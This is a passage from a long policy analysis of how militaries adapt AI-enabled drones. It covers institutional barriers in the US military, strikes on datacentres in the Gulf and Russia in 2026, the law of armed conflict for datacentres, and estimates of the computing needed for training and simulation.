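The comparison depends on that last claim, which is only partly true. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which not every country can get. A better historical parallel might be a Europe in which every power had some railways and one had most of the steel. Clark's second example also fits the compute-first view fairly well. He told From the Crow's Nest that in the American Civil War the Union had many more railways and telegraphs than the Confederacy and also used them better. Because the Union had both advantages, its victory can't show which mattered more.

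#### Barriers and digital rails

Clark and colleagues identify three institutional barriers in the American military: the gap between the people who fight and those who equip them, the separation of operations from intelligence, and a budget process that pays for predicted needs. They estimate that these barriers add weeks for classification reviews, months for moving money and years for formal approvals. Clark traces the budget process to the Cold War, when slow checks against waste and bad choices did little harm because a new weapon took twenty years to build anyway.

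Their remedy is a set of "digital rails". Intelligence pipelines would deliver raw data from operations to engineers, simulation environments would test changes against a simulated enemy, and secure channels would send approved updates to the front within hours. They advise against one central system for the whole military, because everyone would then move at the pace of the slowest mission. Constant change would make equipment harder to maintain and crews harder to train, so Clark proposes keeping a general-purpose force with common training and attaching smaller forces designed for each region. Contractors would look after much of the equipment that changes most often.

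### Eight barriers in the American military

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives a more detailed account of what slows adoption. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, drew on his own service and interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. His case study is autonomous drones, which he considers one of the hardest applications of military AI. For each of eight barriers, he asks how difficult it would be to remove, whether removing it would be wise, and what would happen to it in a total war with an enemy of similar strength.

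| Barrier | Example | Probable effect of total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the hardware that the best models need | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Resistance would continue at first, then give way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one attack drone | Procedures would speed up quickly |
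| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force retiring an old drone | These would be among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Output would rise, but shortages of some parts would persist |
| Testing and evaluation | A robot helicopter flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 | Testing would speed up, with some minimum standard of safety |
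| Integration | Units received new drones without guidance on how to use them | This would stay difficult however urgent the war |
| Oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Approvals might speed up, but human control would still limit the pace |

Steckler's simplest example is the US Army's fitness test. In 2013 the Army began developing a replacement for its test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. It piloted a six-event test in 2017 and made it official in 2022. Problems continued, Congress intervened, and the Army established another version in June 2025, twelve years after it started. The Army was not waiting for an invention, and more computing would not have helped. A fitness test may be slower to change than software, though, because it affects every soldier and attracts political attention.

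In a second example, a military collected the right information but failed to act on it. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache helicopters. Its commander said the success rate of missions rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014 the Army tried to make the pairing permanent, using the Shadow, an ageing drone that was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Crews soon realised that the pairing did not work, and some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The programme nevertheless continued until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler, who served in one of these squadrons, blames a culture that promoted people for reporting success and gave junior leaders few ways to report failure.

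This evidence is strong on how delays happen but weaker on how much each barrier contributes. Steckler does not measure the time lost to each one, and a researcher looking for barriers will tend to find them. In a counterexample from his paper, SpektreWorks, a company that may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone, and American forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. The Pentagon can evidently move quickly when it chooses a small supplier, a simple design and an existing fast-track programme.

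The shortage of batteries and rare earths does not limit software, so Steckler expects it to spread more easily. But people still have to trust it. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, a warship's captain postponed installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. The update was available to the ship, but the captain lacked the training and doctrine that would have made using it seem safe.

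Total war would remove some of these obstacles, but possibly too late. Murray found that most militaries try to impose their pre-war ideas on the war they are fighting and adapt only after great losses. Steckler adds that the United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War. In Iraq and Afghanistan, where American survival was not at stake, the Army and Marine Corps took several years to begin serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine. The Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* therefore urges American leaders to reform their institutions while they can still learn from the war in Ukraine.

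### Whether computing can remove the barriers

Someone who puts computing first can accept much of this and reply that the proposed solution needs datacentres. Simulation is one of Hudson's digital rails, and Clark and colleagues list cloud computing among the enablers of modern warfare. Clark told From the Crow's Nest that the infrastructure behind these technologies is almost all commercial and probably sits in American datacentres. He considers digital technology the United States' biggest advantage over China. Steckler expects demand for computing to grow with autonomy.

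This part of the reply supports the necessity claim but not the speed claim. The Pentagon could rent enough capacity for a large simulation and still wait months for permission to move money. Clark and colleagues make a similar point about AI. They think that if a military lacked the infrastructure to turn AI's suggestions into changes in the field, AI would only work faster inside the same bottlenecks.

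But reform would make computing more important. In the earlier example of a twenty-day cycle, making two days of training ten times faster saved 9 per cent of the time. If slow reviews, funding and testing stretched that cycle to 200 days, the same improvement would save less than 1 per cent. Moving tests from a physical range into simulation also raises computing's share of the cycle, because it replaces days of flying with hours of computing. Clark thinks this move is essential, since producing ideas faster won't help if they go unused because testing is slow. A slow military therefore has more to gain from reorganising than from buying chips, while one that has already reorganised may find that computing limits how fast it can adapt.

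The second part of the reply is that AI can do the paperwork, which is plausible for preparing documents. Models can draft contracts, compare test results and summarise reports from the front. Clark suggests using software to remove details that would reveal intelligence sources, so that engineers could see the rest sooner. SCSP recommends analytical AI to help the Pentagon combine lessons from different sources and learn faster. If most of a six-month approval is spent writing and reading, AI could eliminate most of that time.

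Many delays have other causes. Clark points out that planners write a budget about three years before it takes effect, partly because the law requires congressional approval. Even if AI wrote the request in an afternoon, the money would still arrive years later. Congress has helped by allowing some acquisition officials to move money between programmes without asking again. A better summary of the reports on the Shadow would not have helped the Army if the officers who wrote them had an incentive to praise it. SCSP recommends assessing all military leaders on their tolerance for risk and on how they encourage learning in subordinates, which computing cannot replace.

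The reply therefore holds where work is slow because there is too much of it, but not where someone lacks the authority or incentive to act. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much American delay comes from each cause. The long waits that Clark and Steckler describe suggest that a lack of authority or incentive causes a large share of it, at least in peacetime.

### When speed does harm

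Kendrick Kuo, a scholar of military innovation, has found that hurried innovation can weaken a force, though both sides of this argument tend to treat faster change as better. A service under pressure may give up older capabilities to pay for new ones before it knows whether the new ones work, and then enter a war without either.

Steckler gives several examples of harm caused by haste. In Vietnam, the military introduced the M-16 rifle rapidly, which left marines with a weapon that often failed. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Delay can be just as deadly. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and hundreds died because the vehicles took years to arrive. The right speed depends on what happens when a change fails. A Ukrainian soldier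 told Steckler that if a cheap drone performs badly, his unit simply stops using it. A navy can't simply stop using the software that controls a ship's air defences.

People can also fail to keep up with fast software. Kreps imagines two allied teams that receive the same intelligence but use AI systems with different default settings. One team fires on the system's recommendation, while the other waits for a person to check it. Both systems work, but the teams can no longer coordinate a strike. Kreps also recalls the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress.

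Testing and training therefore slow adaptation but are also part of it, and a military that cuts them may field mistakes as quickly as improvements. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered a cut of nearly 74 per cent to its testing office's staff. Steckler would rather give testers more staff, better simulations and teams that try to fool the systems as an enemy would.

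## The case that access under attack matters most, and what strikes on datacentres have shown

Both earlier views mostly assume that forces can use their country's computing capacity. Kaluderovic thinks an enemy can take much of it away. She expects the advantage to go to the side that keeps computing and adapting under attack, and writes that victory "will not hinge on who possesses the most servers in aggregate". Her article came out in March 2026, the month Iranian drones struck Amazon's datacentres in the Gulf. Later attacks, especially Ukraine's in October, allow a partial test of her argument.

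### Computing when the links fail

Kaluderovic opens with a battle that she says is fictional. In May 2026 a Ukrainian commander near Kharkiv launches 800 air and ground drones that rely on software in a Western cloud to coordinate them. Eighteen minutes later Russian jammers cut the links. The drones keep following their original instructions, and nobody can redirect them to the Russian guns, which have moved. The story illustrates a weakness but is not evidence of how common it is. The drones fail because their designers left the coordinating software in a distant datacentre, which is the design she wants armies to avoid.

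Her factual case begins with Ukraine, where by mid-2022 ministries, universities, companies and individuals had moved more than ten petabytes (ten million gigabytes) of data to Western clouds, out of reach of Russian missiles, which helped keep the state running. Fighting units that want to use the same clouds also need a good connection, and many depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. A Starlink terminal can send only 10 to 30 megabits per second, and a high-definition video feed takes about 10, so each terminal can carry one to three feeds.

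In Kaluderovic's example, 1,000 drones would need 10,000 megabits per second to send raw video, but only 100 if they processed the video on board and sent just targeting data. By her figures, the raw video would fill 333 to 1,000 terminals and the targeting data four to ten. She accepts that no commander would stream video from every drone, but the drones must also report their positions and resend any data that jamming has garbled.

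In her four layers, each job runs on computers that troops can probably still reach when they need them. Clouds in allied countries train models and analyse data from the whole theatre of war. They have the most computing power and are the hardest for the enemy to bomb, but they depend most on communications links.

Datacentres inside the country handle logistics, command systems and coordination between regions. They have shorter links, but they are within reach of missiles and need a great deal of electricity. Kaluderovic counts about 58 datacentres in Ukraine and 251 in Russia. She reports that Russian attacks have destroyed about nine gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, roughly half the pre-war total. She calls the result a trap, because less electricity means less computing at home, and so more dependence on foreign clouds and on links that Russia can attack.

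The forward nodes that travel with brigades and battalions should be able to direct hundreds of drones after links to higher headquarters have failed. Kaluderovic estimates that a node might cost $2 million, or $5 million with hardening, backup power and cooling, and considers this modest compared with the price of armoured vehicles. But a $5 million node directing 500 drones would add $10,000 to the cost of each, many times the price of the cheapest attack drones.

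The last layer is the chip on the drone. Some Ukrainian interceptors carry an optical module that costs less than a smartphone. Once the module has locked on to a Russian drone, the interceptor switches off its radio link, so the enemy has no signal to jam. But all the module can do is guide the interceptor into that one target.

How much a broken link matters depends on whether the work can wait. Suppose a force has ten times its enemy's computing capacity but can reach its own datacentre only a fifth of the time. It can still do twice as much work that can wait, such as sorting yesterday's footage, as the enemy can. But if it needs answers within a second, four requests in five will fail, and extra capacity in the same datacentre won't help.

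Most of an adaptation cycle can tolerate delay. To teach a model to recognise a new vehicle, a unit has to send out footage and get back a fairly small file. Sending 100 gigabytes of footage at 10 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, and someone could also drive it to the datacentre on a disk. An afternoon of jamming would hardly delay a cycle that lasts days or weeks. Redirecting 800 drones in flight is much more urgent, but that is part of commanding a battle already under way rather than adaptation, which mostly prepares a force for later battles.

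The argument that access matters most is therefore stronger for fighting than for adapting, unless the enemy can keep links down for weeks or destroy the places where engineers work. Kaluderovic thinks a long outage is possible. She calls Starlink a single point of failure and warns that if jamming, a cyberattack or a change of company policy shut it off, Ukraine's current way of fighting would collapse within days.

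### Dispersed clouds or hardened sites at home

Planners who accept that datacentres need protection disagree about where to put them. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) proposes that the United States keep its most important government work in hardened cloud zones on American soil. These zones would be spread across widely separated sites, with local power grids that can run when the national grid fails. Rough, a cloud engineer, worries that the military increasingly depends on companies whose obligations come from service contracts.

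Herzinger (2026), in *Gathering Clouds*, replies that governments may mistake local control for resilience. He is Microsoft's defence and national security policy lead for Asia, and discloses that his employer stands to benefit if governments accept his argument. He wants governments to build "digital strategic depth", the ability to sustain and regenerate military, government and economic power despite disruption to digital infrastructure. Armies once got depth from territory, which let them retreat while their factories kept working. Herzinger thinks long-range drones and missiles mean distance now protects less, but that states can get some of the same benefit by moving data and computing around.

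Digital strategic depth has three parts. Dispersion means spreading data and computing across places and legal jurisdictions, so that no single attack can reach everything. Elasticity is the technical ability to shift work to other machines and rebuild it there. Optionality means writing contracts and designing software so that a government can drop a supplier that fails or withdraws. Herzinger finds all three in the Pentagon's solicitation for a new cloud marketplace. It requires each provider to have datacentres at least 400 miles apart on separate power grids, and devices that lose their connection must keep every function that doesn't need a live link.

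He argues against relying on sovereign datacentres, meaning sites that a state builds and owns at home, because an enemy can plan an attack on a fixed building with a known address, however well the state defends it. Accidental fires at South Korean datacentres in 2022 and 2025 showed the same weakness when they disrupted hundreds of government services. An example from Rough also supports his argument. South Korea had gathered more than a thousand military computer systems into one integrated centre, and in 2016 North Korean hackers stole about 235 gigabytes of classified files from it.

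But a government that moves its computing abroad depends more on cables and on foreign goodwill. Rough notes that after an earthquake damaged undersea cables near Taiwan in 2006, repairs took 49 days. American and Chinese companies are both building datacentres in Johor, Malaysia. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, China would be unlikely to attack Malaysia in a regional war but might use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access. Herzinger accepts that suppliers and allied governments can interrupt a service, and recommends using several clouds, writing safeguards into contracts and encrypting data with keys that the state controls. Encryption can stop a foreign host from reading the data, but the host could still shut down the servers.

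Much of the disagreement depends on the size of the country. The United States can put sites 400 miles apart within its own territory, and Rough's proposal already includes dispersal. Bahrain is about 30 miles long, so it has to choose between keeping data under its own law and keeping it far from an attack. Herzinger says each state should choose its own degree of localisation, and expects survivability to fall as localisation increases. That expectation seems right for Bahrain but may be wrong for a large country with good air defences, reliable power and doubtful allies.

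### What the strikes destroyed and what recovered

CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks on datacentres by 17 October 2026, and more have followed. The best-documented attacks come from two wars. In one, the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated across the Gulf. In the other, Russia and Ukraine have struck each other's datacentres.

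| Target | What it lost | What recovered | Measured military effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government datacentres, 2022 | Extent unclear | The state kept working, partly by moving data abroad | None known |
| Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain, March 2026 | Banking, payment and consumer services; some data | Most customers restarted in other regions | None known |
| Bank Sepah's datacentre in Tehran, 11 March 2026 | Online banking and military salary payments | Not known | Disrupted pay; no known effect on operations |
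| Three Yandex sites in Russia, 8–11 October 2026 | Cloud and consumer services; 2.84 per cent of cloud customers' data | Most services, within weeks | None known |
| A Sberbank site in Russia, October 2026 | Part of a centre still under construction | Not known | None known |

Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government datacentres were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in 2022. Russia has attacked Ukrainian datacentres since then, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes Ukraine's October strikes as retaliation. There are no known reliable figures for what the later Russian strikes destroyed or how they affected Ukrainian forces.

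Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacentres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. They wrecked equipment and cut power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Amazon groups its datacentres into availability zones, with separate power and networks, so that an accident in one should not affect the others. According to Herzinger, this design allowed for the loss of one zone, but the strikes disabled several at once. Engineers can treat accidents in separate zones as nearly independent, which makes two on the same day very unlikely, but an enemy can choose to attack both zones.

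Customers with copies outside the Gulf restored them and carried on. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore access to resources and data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites. Herzinger regards the migration out of the region as evidence that digital depth worked under attack. The migration does support dispersion, but some cloud customers still lost data, so buying cloud services does not by itself provide depth.

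The strike in Tehran had the clearest military connection. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that a datacentre linked to Bank Sepah held salary data for the army and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and that the strike disrupted their pay. Late pay can damage morale, but no public evidence shows that any Iranian unit fought worse or adapted more slowly because of it.

Ukraine's October strikes are a larger test. In four days, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six datacentres run by Yandex, often called Russia's Google. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that the sites in Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely and that several modules failed at the one in Kaluga. Taxi drivers could not withdraw their earnings, and two federal systems, for veterinary oversight and for tracing pesticides, went into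 emergency mode. The disruption reached at least six countries. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the facilities hit that month, including Sberbank's, account for roughly 11 per cent of Russia's datacentre capacity.

Yandex's search, maps, taxi and email services began to return within days. The company arranged for three competitors to take on affected cloud customers more quickly, so spare capacity elsewhere in Russia absorbed some of the loss. By 10 November, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), Yandex had restored access to 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data. The rest, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, belonged to customers with no backup on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly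 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex has since turned on backups by default and opened new zones at undisclosed locations.

Replacing hardware takes longer than restoring data. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries of new equipment could take as long as six months, and other companies doubted that anyone could get large quantities before the end of 2026. Even a well-backed-up cloud can therefore lose capacity for half a year, and it would have less to spare if it were struck again in that time. Russian operators have started buying protection against drones, and The Insider reports that they expect customers to pay for it through higher prices.

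Nobody has published a measurement showing that these strikes slowed Russian forces or their adaptation. Ukraine's president suggested that activity by Russian social media bots had fallen, but others soon disputed this. An effect could have gone unreported, since armies conceal such damage and, as CEOBS observes, coverage has concentrated on lost services and resilience. Analysts of the bombing of industry in the Second World War also found it hard to establish how far the destruction of buildings had weakened armies. The record does show that a strike can disrupt ordinary life across a country within hours, and that recovery depends heavily on whether copies of the data exist elsewhere.

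Comparing Russia and Ukraine, Kaluderovic wrote that Russia had accepted weaker computing in exchange for control, by keeping military work in domestic datacentres connected by fibre. She warned that Ukraine's long-range strikes could reach those datacentres, and in October they reached some of the largest commercial ones. Russia's 251 datacentres make it more resilient only to the extent that one can take over another's work.

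### Damage to training capacity

A company can restart an email service on almost any spare servers if it has a copy of the data. A large training run is harder to move, because few other sites may have enough closely linked chips. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex are the main test of what happens to training capacity under attack, because the datacentres it hit housed all three of the company's supercomputers. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. The three together provide 50.36 petaflops, or about 50 million billion operations per second. They run on Nvidia A100s, American chips that Russia can't easily replace.

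The first expert assessments were bleak. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) republished an investigation by the science outlet T-invariant, which had interviewed four computing specialists. All were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had been seriously damaged, mainly because smoke could have reached the electronics. Cleaning could take months, and replacing the chips years.

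On 26 October Yandex said that all three machines were undamaged. According to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026), the company had removed them from their old locations and was installing them at new ones, where they would continue training language models. The three work independently, so Yandex did not need one site large enough for them all.

Yandex's statement is probably the better evidence on the condition of the chips, since its engineers had access to them and the specialists were reasoning from how the buildings are cooled. But Yandex also has investors and customers to reassure, and no independent inspection is known. Even if the statement is true, the strikes interrupted training. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes Yandex on what the machines would do "once brought back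 online", so they were still out of service on 26 October, 18 days after the attack on Sasovo and 15 after the one on Vladimir. Eighteen days is about 5 per cent of a year's training, whereas a six-month outage would be half.

The case is weaker evidence about frontier training sites. Yandex's three machines contain a few thousand chips of a 2020 design, while the Modern War Institute describes training clusters of more than 100,000 chips and a planned campus in Texas that would use eleven gigawatts. Moving a cluster of that size would require another site with as much power and cooling. Developers prefer to keep a training run on one site, but the fear of attack is a reason to divide it. Yandex's three separate machines were easier to rehouse partly because none was very large.

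A model can survive the loss of the datacentre where it was trained. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. New chips can't replace a military's labelled footage if the only copy is lost. A military that keeps copies of its footage and models elsewhere can keep using the models, and can resume training when it finds more chips.

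The military importance of Yandex's machines is also unclear. The company uses them for its own services and language models, and there is no public evidence that Russian units relied on them to update drones. Engineers can train small models on a workstation, so destroying all three supercomputers could have set back Russia's AI industry by years without delaying the next change to a drone's software.

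### Changed plans in the Gulf

Threats alone can reduce future capacity. Planners first conceived Stargate UAE, the most prominent project in the Gulf, as a ten-square-mile AI campus. Iran has explicitly threatened it, and the Council on Foreign Relations says the project is now reportedly under review. The cost of insuring sites in the region has risen. In October Iran's security chief warned that datacentres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed.

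Companies have not abandoned the region. Amazon has promised to replace its damaged equipment, and the Modern War Institute reports that Saudi Arabia and Oman are committing to datacentres of several gigawatts. Cheap energy still attracts investors, but they have to weigh it against the risk of attack. Technology companies cannot remove that risk themselves because, as CSIS observes, they have no air defences. CSIS wants the United States to declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country, share intelligence with those companies sooner, and consider acting as a backup insurer. Insurance would help pay for rebuilding, but a customer would still have to find computing elsewhere during a war.

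### When the law permits an attack

The law of armed conflict has no separate category for "dual-use" datacentres, which serve both civilians and armed forces. A building is either a military objective, which a belligerent may attack subject to further rules, or a civilian object, which it may not. Article 52 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but states widely accept this test as customary law, which also binds those three countries.

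A datacentre running an army's targeting software would normally meet the first condition, but one serving only shops and hospitals would not, even if its owner sells computing to the same army elsewhere. The law requires a judgement about each building and what happens in it, whatever the nationality of its owner. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is not. In March an outlet affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard named 29 sites belonging to American technology companies, and Iran later declared 18 companies legitimate targets, but these lists do not settle whether Iran's targets were lawful.

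The second condition is hard to apply to cloud computing because work can move easily between sites. A site that ran military software on Monday might run none by Thursday. Destroying it would then offer little or no military advantage, but the attacker may have no reliable way of knowing whether the software is still there.

The legal status of datacentres used for training is harder to settle. Lawyers generally accept that a weapons factory is a military objective, and a datacentre that trains targeting models for an army looks similar. The comparison is much weaker for a datacentre training a commercial model that the army might later rent. Rough asks whether a pre-emptive cyberattack on a Chinese datacentre hosting military AI training would be an act of war or a proportionate response, and wants governments to agree on rules before a crisis forces them to decide.

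Whether payroll is a military objective is disputed for another reason. The United States holds that objects which sustain an enemy's ability to fight can qualify, while many other states and lawyers require a closer connection to military action. Bank Sepah's salary records are easier to classify as a military objective under the American view.

Even when a datacentre is a military objective, the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. It must also call off the attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Inconvenience, such as being unable to call a taxi, does not count. Deaths in a hospital that has lost its records might count if the attacker could have foreseen them, but lawyers disagree about how indirect a harm can be and still count. They also disagree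 about whether data is an "object". The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts concluded it is not. On that view, destroying a civilian company's servers counts as damage, but losing the files on them does not count separately.

The protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Russia's earlier strikes could not by themselves make the Yandex sites lawful targets. Whether they were lawful targets depends on what the sites were doing for Russian forces and what advantage Ukraine could reasonably expect from disabling them.

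Defenders are also obliged, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. Digital strategic depth can conflict with these obligations. Herzinger considers it an advantage that the scale of a dispersed cloud hides data from an attacker, but an army that spreads its work through commercial datacentres may turn buildings full of civilian customers' servers into military objectives. Separate government-owned sites would reduce that danger but make it easier for the enemy to identify targets.

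## How much computing a military adaptation needs

Engineers can estimate how much computing a training job needs from the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of passes through that data. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but that matters little here because training a frontier model can take tens of millions of times as much computing as updating a drone's vehicle-recognition software.

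### Three training jobs

For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, the usual rule is

*C* = 6*ND*.

*C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the 6 by counting the operations for each token. Processing a token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, for 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4*N*, which brings the total to about 6*N* per token.

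The rule implies a trade-off between the size of a model and the length of its training text, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. With 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer could train a model of a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or one half that size on twice as much text. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* then counts only the parameters used. The rule leaves out the computation needed to relate the words in a passage to one another, which is small unless the passages are very long.

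The times below assume a chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical maximum at the precision common in training. Chips rarely reach their theoretical speed, partly because they have to wait for data.

| Job | Assumptions | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a small image detector | 80 billion operations to process an image, three times that to train on it; 50,000 images; 100 passes | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 50 minutes on one chip |
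| Fine-tuning a language model | 8 billion parameters; 100 million tokens; one pass | 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 3 hours 20 minutes on one chip |
| Training a very large model | A total of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29 days on 100,000 chips |

Training the detector takes 240 billion operations for one pass over one image, 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> for one pass over all 50,000 images, and a hundred times that for the whole job. Small models often run inefficiently on large chips, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed the job would take a little over eight hours, which fits into one night.

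Fine-tuning may not fit on one chip, even when the running time is short, because it needs a lot of memory. Common methods use about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for this model, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100. Engineers can spread the work over a few chips, or leave most of the model unchanged and train a small addition to it. Either way, an army needs one or two servers rather than a datacentre.

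The largest job takes about 80 million times as many operations as retraining the detector. One chip would need about 7,900 years to finish it, so a country without a big cluster can't get it done just by running it for longer. The necessity claim is therefore true for training very large models. Most changes to drone software, however, need so little computing that almost any army has enough.

### What faster training saves

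Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, turns the earlier calculation of time saved into a speed-up for the whole adaptation cycle. If *p* is training's share of the cycle and training becomes *k* times faster, the cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

However large *k* becomes, the cycle can never speed up by more than 1/(1 − *p*).

Two illustrative cycles show how much depends on *p*. In one, a team retrains a detector in 21 days, allowing a whole day for training. In the other, a state spends 150 days producing and introducing its own large model, including 90 days of training. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 90 days on about 32,000 chips.

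| Speed of training | 21-day cycle, 1 day of training | 150-day cycle, 90 days of training |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 20.5 days | 105 days |
| Ten times as fast | 20.1 days | 69 days |
| Instantaneous | 20 days | 60 days |

Doubling the speed saves the second team 45 days, while ten times the computing saves the detector team less than a day. In practice both would save somewhat less, because twice as many chips rarely train a model twice as fast. The chips have to exchange more results, and a small job may not divide into enough pieces to use them all.

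Waiting for a chip also adds to training time. If an army's thirty teams share one chip, the last in the queue may wait a day to run a 50-minute job. A few more chips would shorten the wait considerably, but once each team can start when it is ready, further chips add little.

These cycle lengths are made up, and measured ones are scarce. The best-documented example outside Ukraine is Project AMMO, which the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit set up to keep the target-recognition models on underwater drones up to date. The models were initially for finding mines. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy used the new software in an exercise in autumn 2023 and cut the time needed to update a model by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days.

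Faster training alone could have produced the 97 per cent cut, a 33-fold speed-up, only if training had originally taken at least 97 per cent of the six months. In six months, one chip can do about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, enough to retrain the detector in the table some 5,000 times. Unless the Navy's models were enormously larger than that detector, something other than training must have taken most of the six months.

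Published accounts credit the improvement to commercial software that connects the steps of updating a model, but none breaks down the original six months into training and other work. Domino's *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* reports larger reductions, from twelve months to six days for retraining and from six months to six days for deployment to the vehicles. Domino sells some of the software, and its starting point for retraining is twice that in the earlier reports. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but even the smaller figure is far more than a faster chip could have achieved in the 21-day example.

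Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports a follow-on award to extend the work beyond mines, so the Navy evidently thought the software was worth paying for.

A lack of usable data can delay a team before training begins. Steckler quotes the manager of Project Linchpin, the US Army's programme for supplying AI to its other programmes, who said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled. An official working on AI for the Navy's surface ships said the Navy captures only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce. A team in that position might spend weeks collecting its 50,000 images and less than an hour training on them.

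The drone's chip is another limit. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models available for edge devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. A bigger datacentre could train a better detector, but the drone might not be able to run it.

### Experiments, simulation and everyday use

The table covers only the final training run, and engineers usually do many others first. They try different mixes of images, model sizes and settings, then keep whichever version does best in testing. Training 200 versions of the detector would take one chip about a week. With 200 chips, the team could train them all in 50 minutes. More computing does speed up adaptation here, because the trials are independent and can run at the same time.

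Even so, the totals stay modest. Suppose an army retrains 500 detectors every week, for different drones, cameras and parts of the front, and tries 200 versions of each. Those 100,000 training jobs would need about 500 chips running all week. At the H100's launch price, the chips would cost $17 million, excluding servers, power and staff. This lavish programme would use 0.5% of the 100,000 chips in the frontier example.

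Simulation can take much more computing than training. If each trial simulates a ten-minute flight and occupies one chip for ten minutes, 10,000 trials need 69 chip-days, about 2,000 times as much chip time as retraining the detector once. A hundred chips would finish in 17 hours. The number of trials an army needs depends on what it is testing. A cheap quadcopter may need a few dozen, and real test flights may be quicker than simulation. Software that chooses between targets may need testing in a great many simulated situations that nobody could safely stage on a range.

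Synthetic data, meaning training examples produced by software, adds to the computing needed. A model takes about 2*N* operations to produce a token. If engineers had a trillion-parameter model write the 100 million tokens for the fine-tuning job, the text would take about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, roughly 40 times as many as the fine-tuning itself. If they threw away nine drafts in ten, it would take about 400 times as many. An army without the hardware for that could still rent access to the large model if its owner agreed.

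Everyday use also eventually takes more computing than training. Training a language model takes 6*N* operations per token and using it takes about 2*N*, so use overtakes training once the model has processed about three times its training text. The fine-tuned model reaches that point after 300 million tokens, and the detector reaches it after 15 million images. A thousand drones, each examining 30 frames a second, would process that many images in just over eight minutes, but they would do it on their own chips, not in a datacentre. Language models that help headquarters staff often do run in datacentres, and an army that gave one to every officer could need far more capacity to run the models than to train them.

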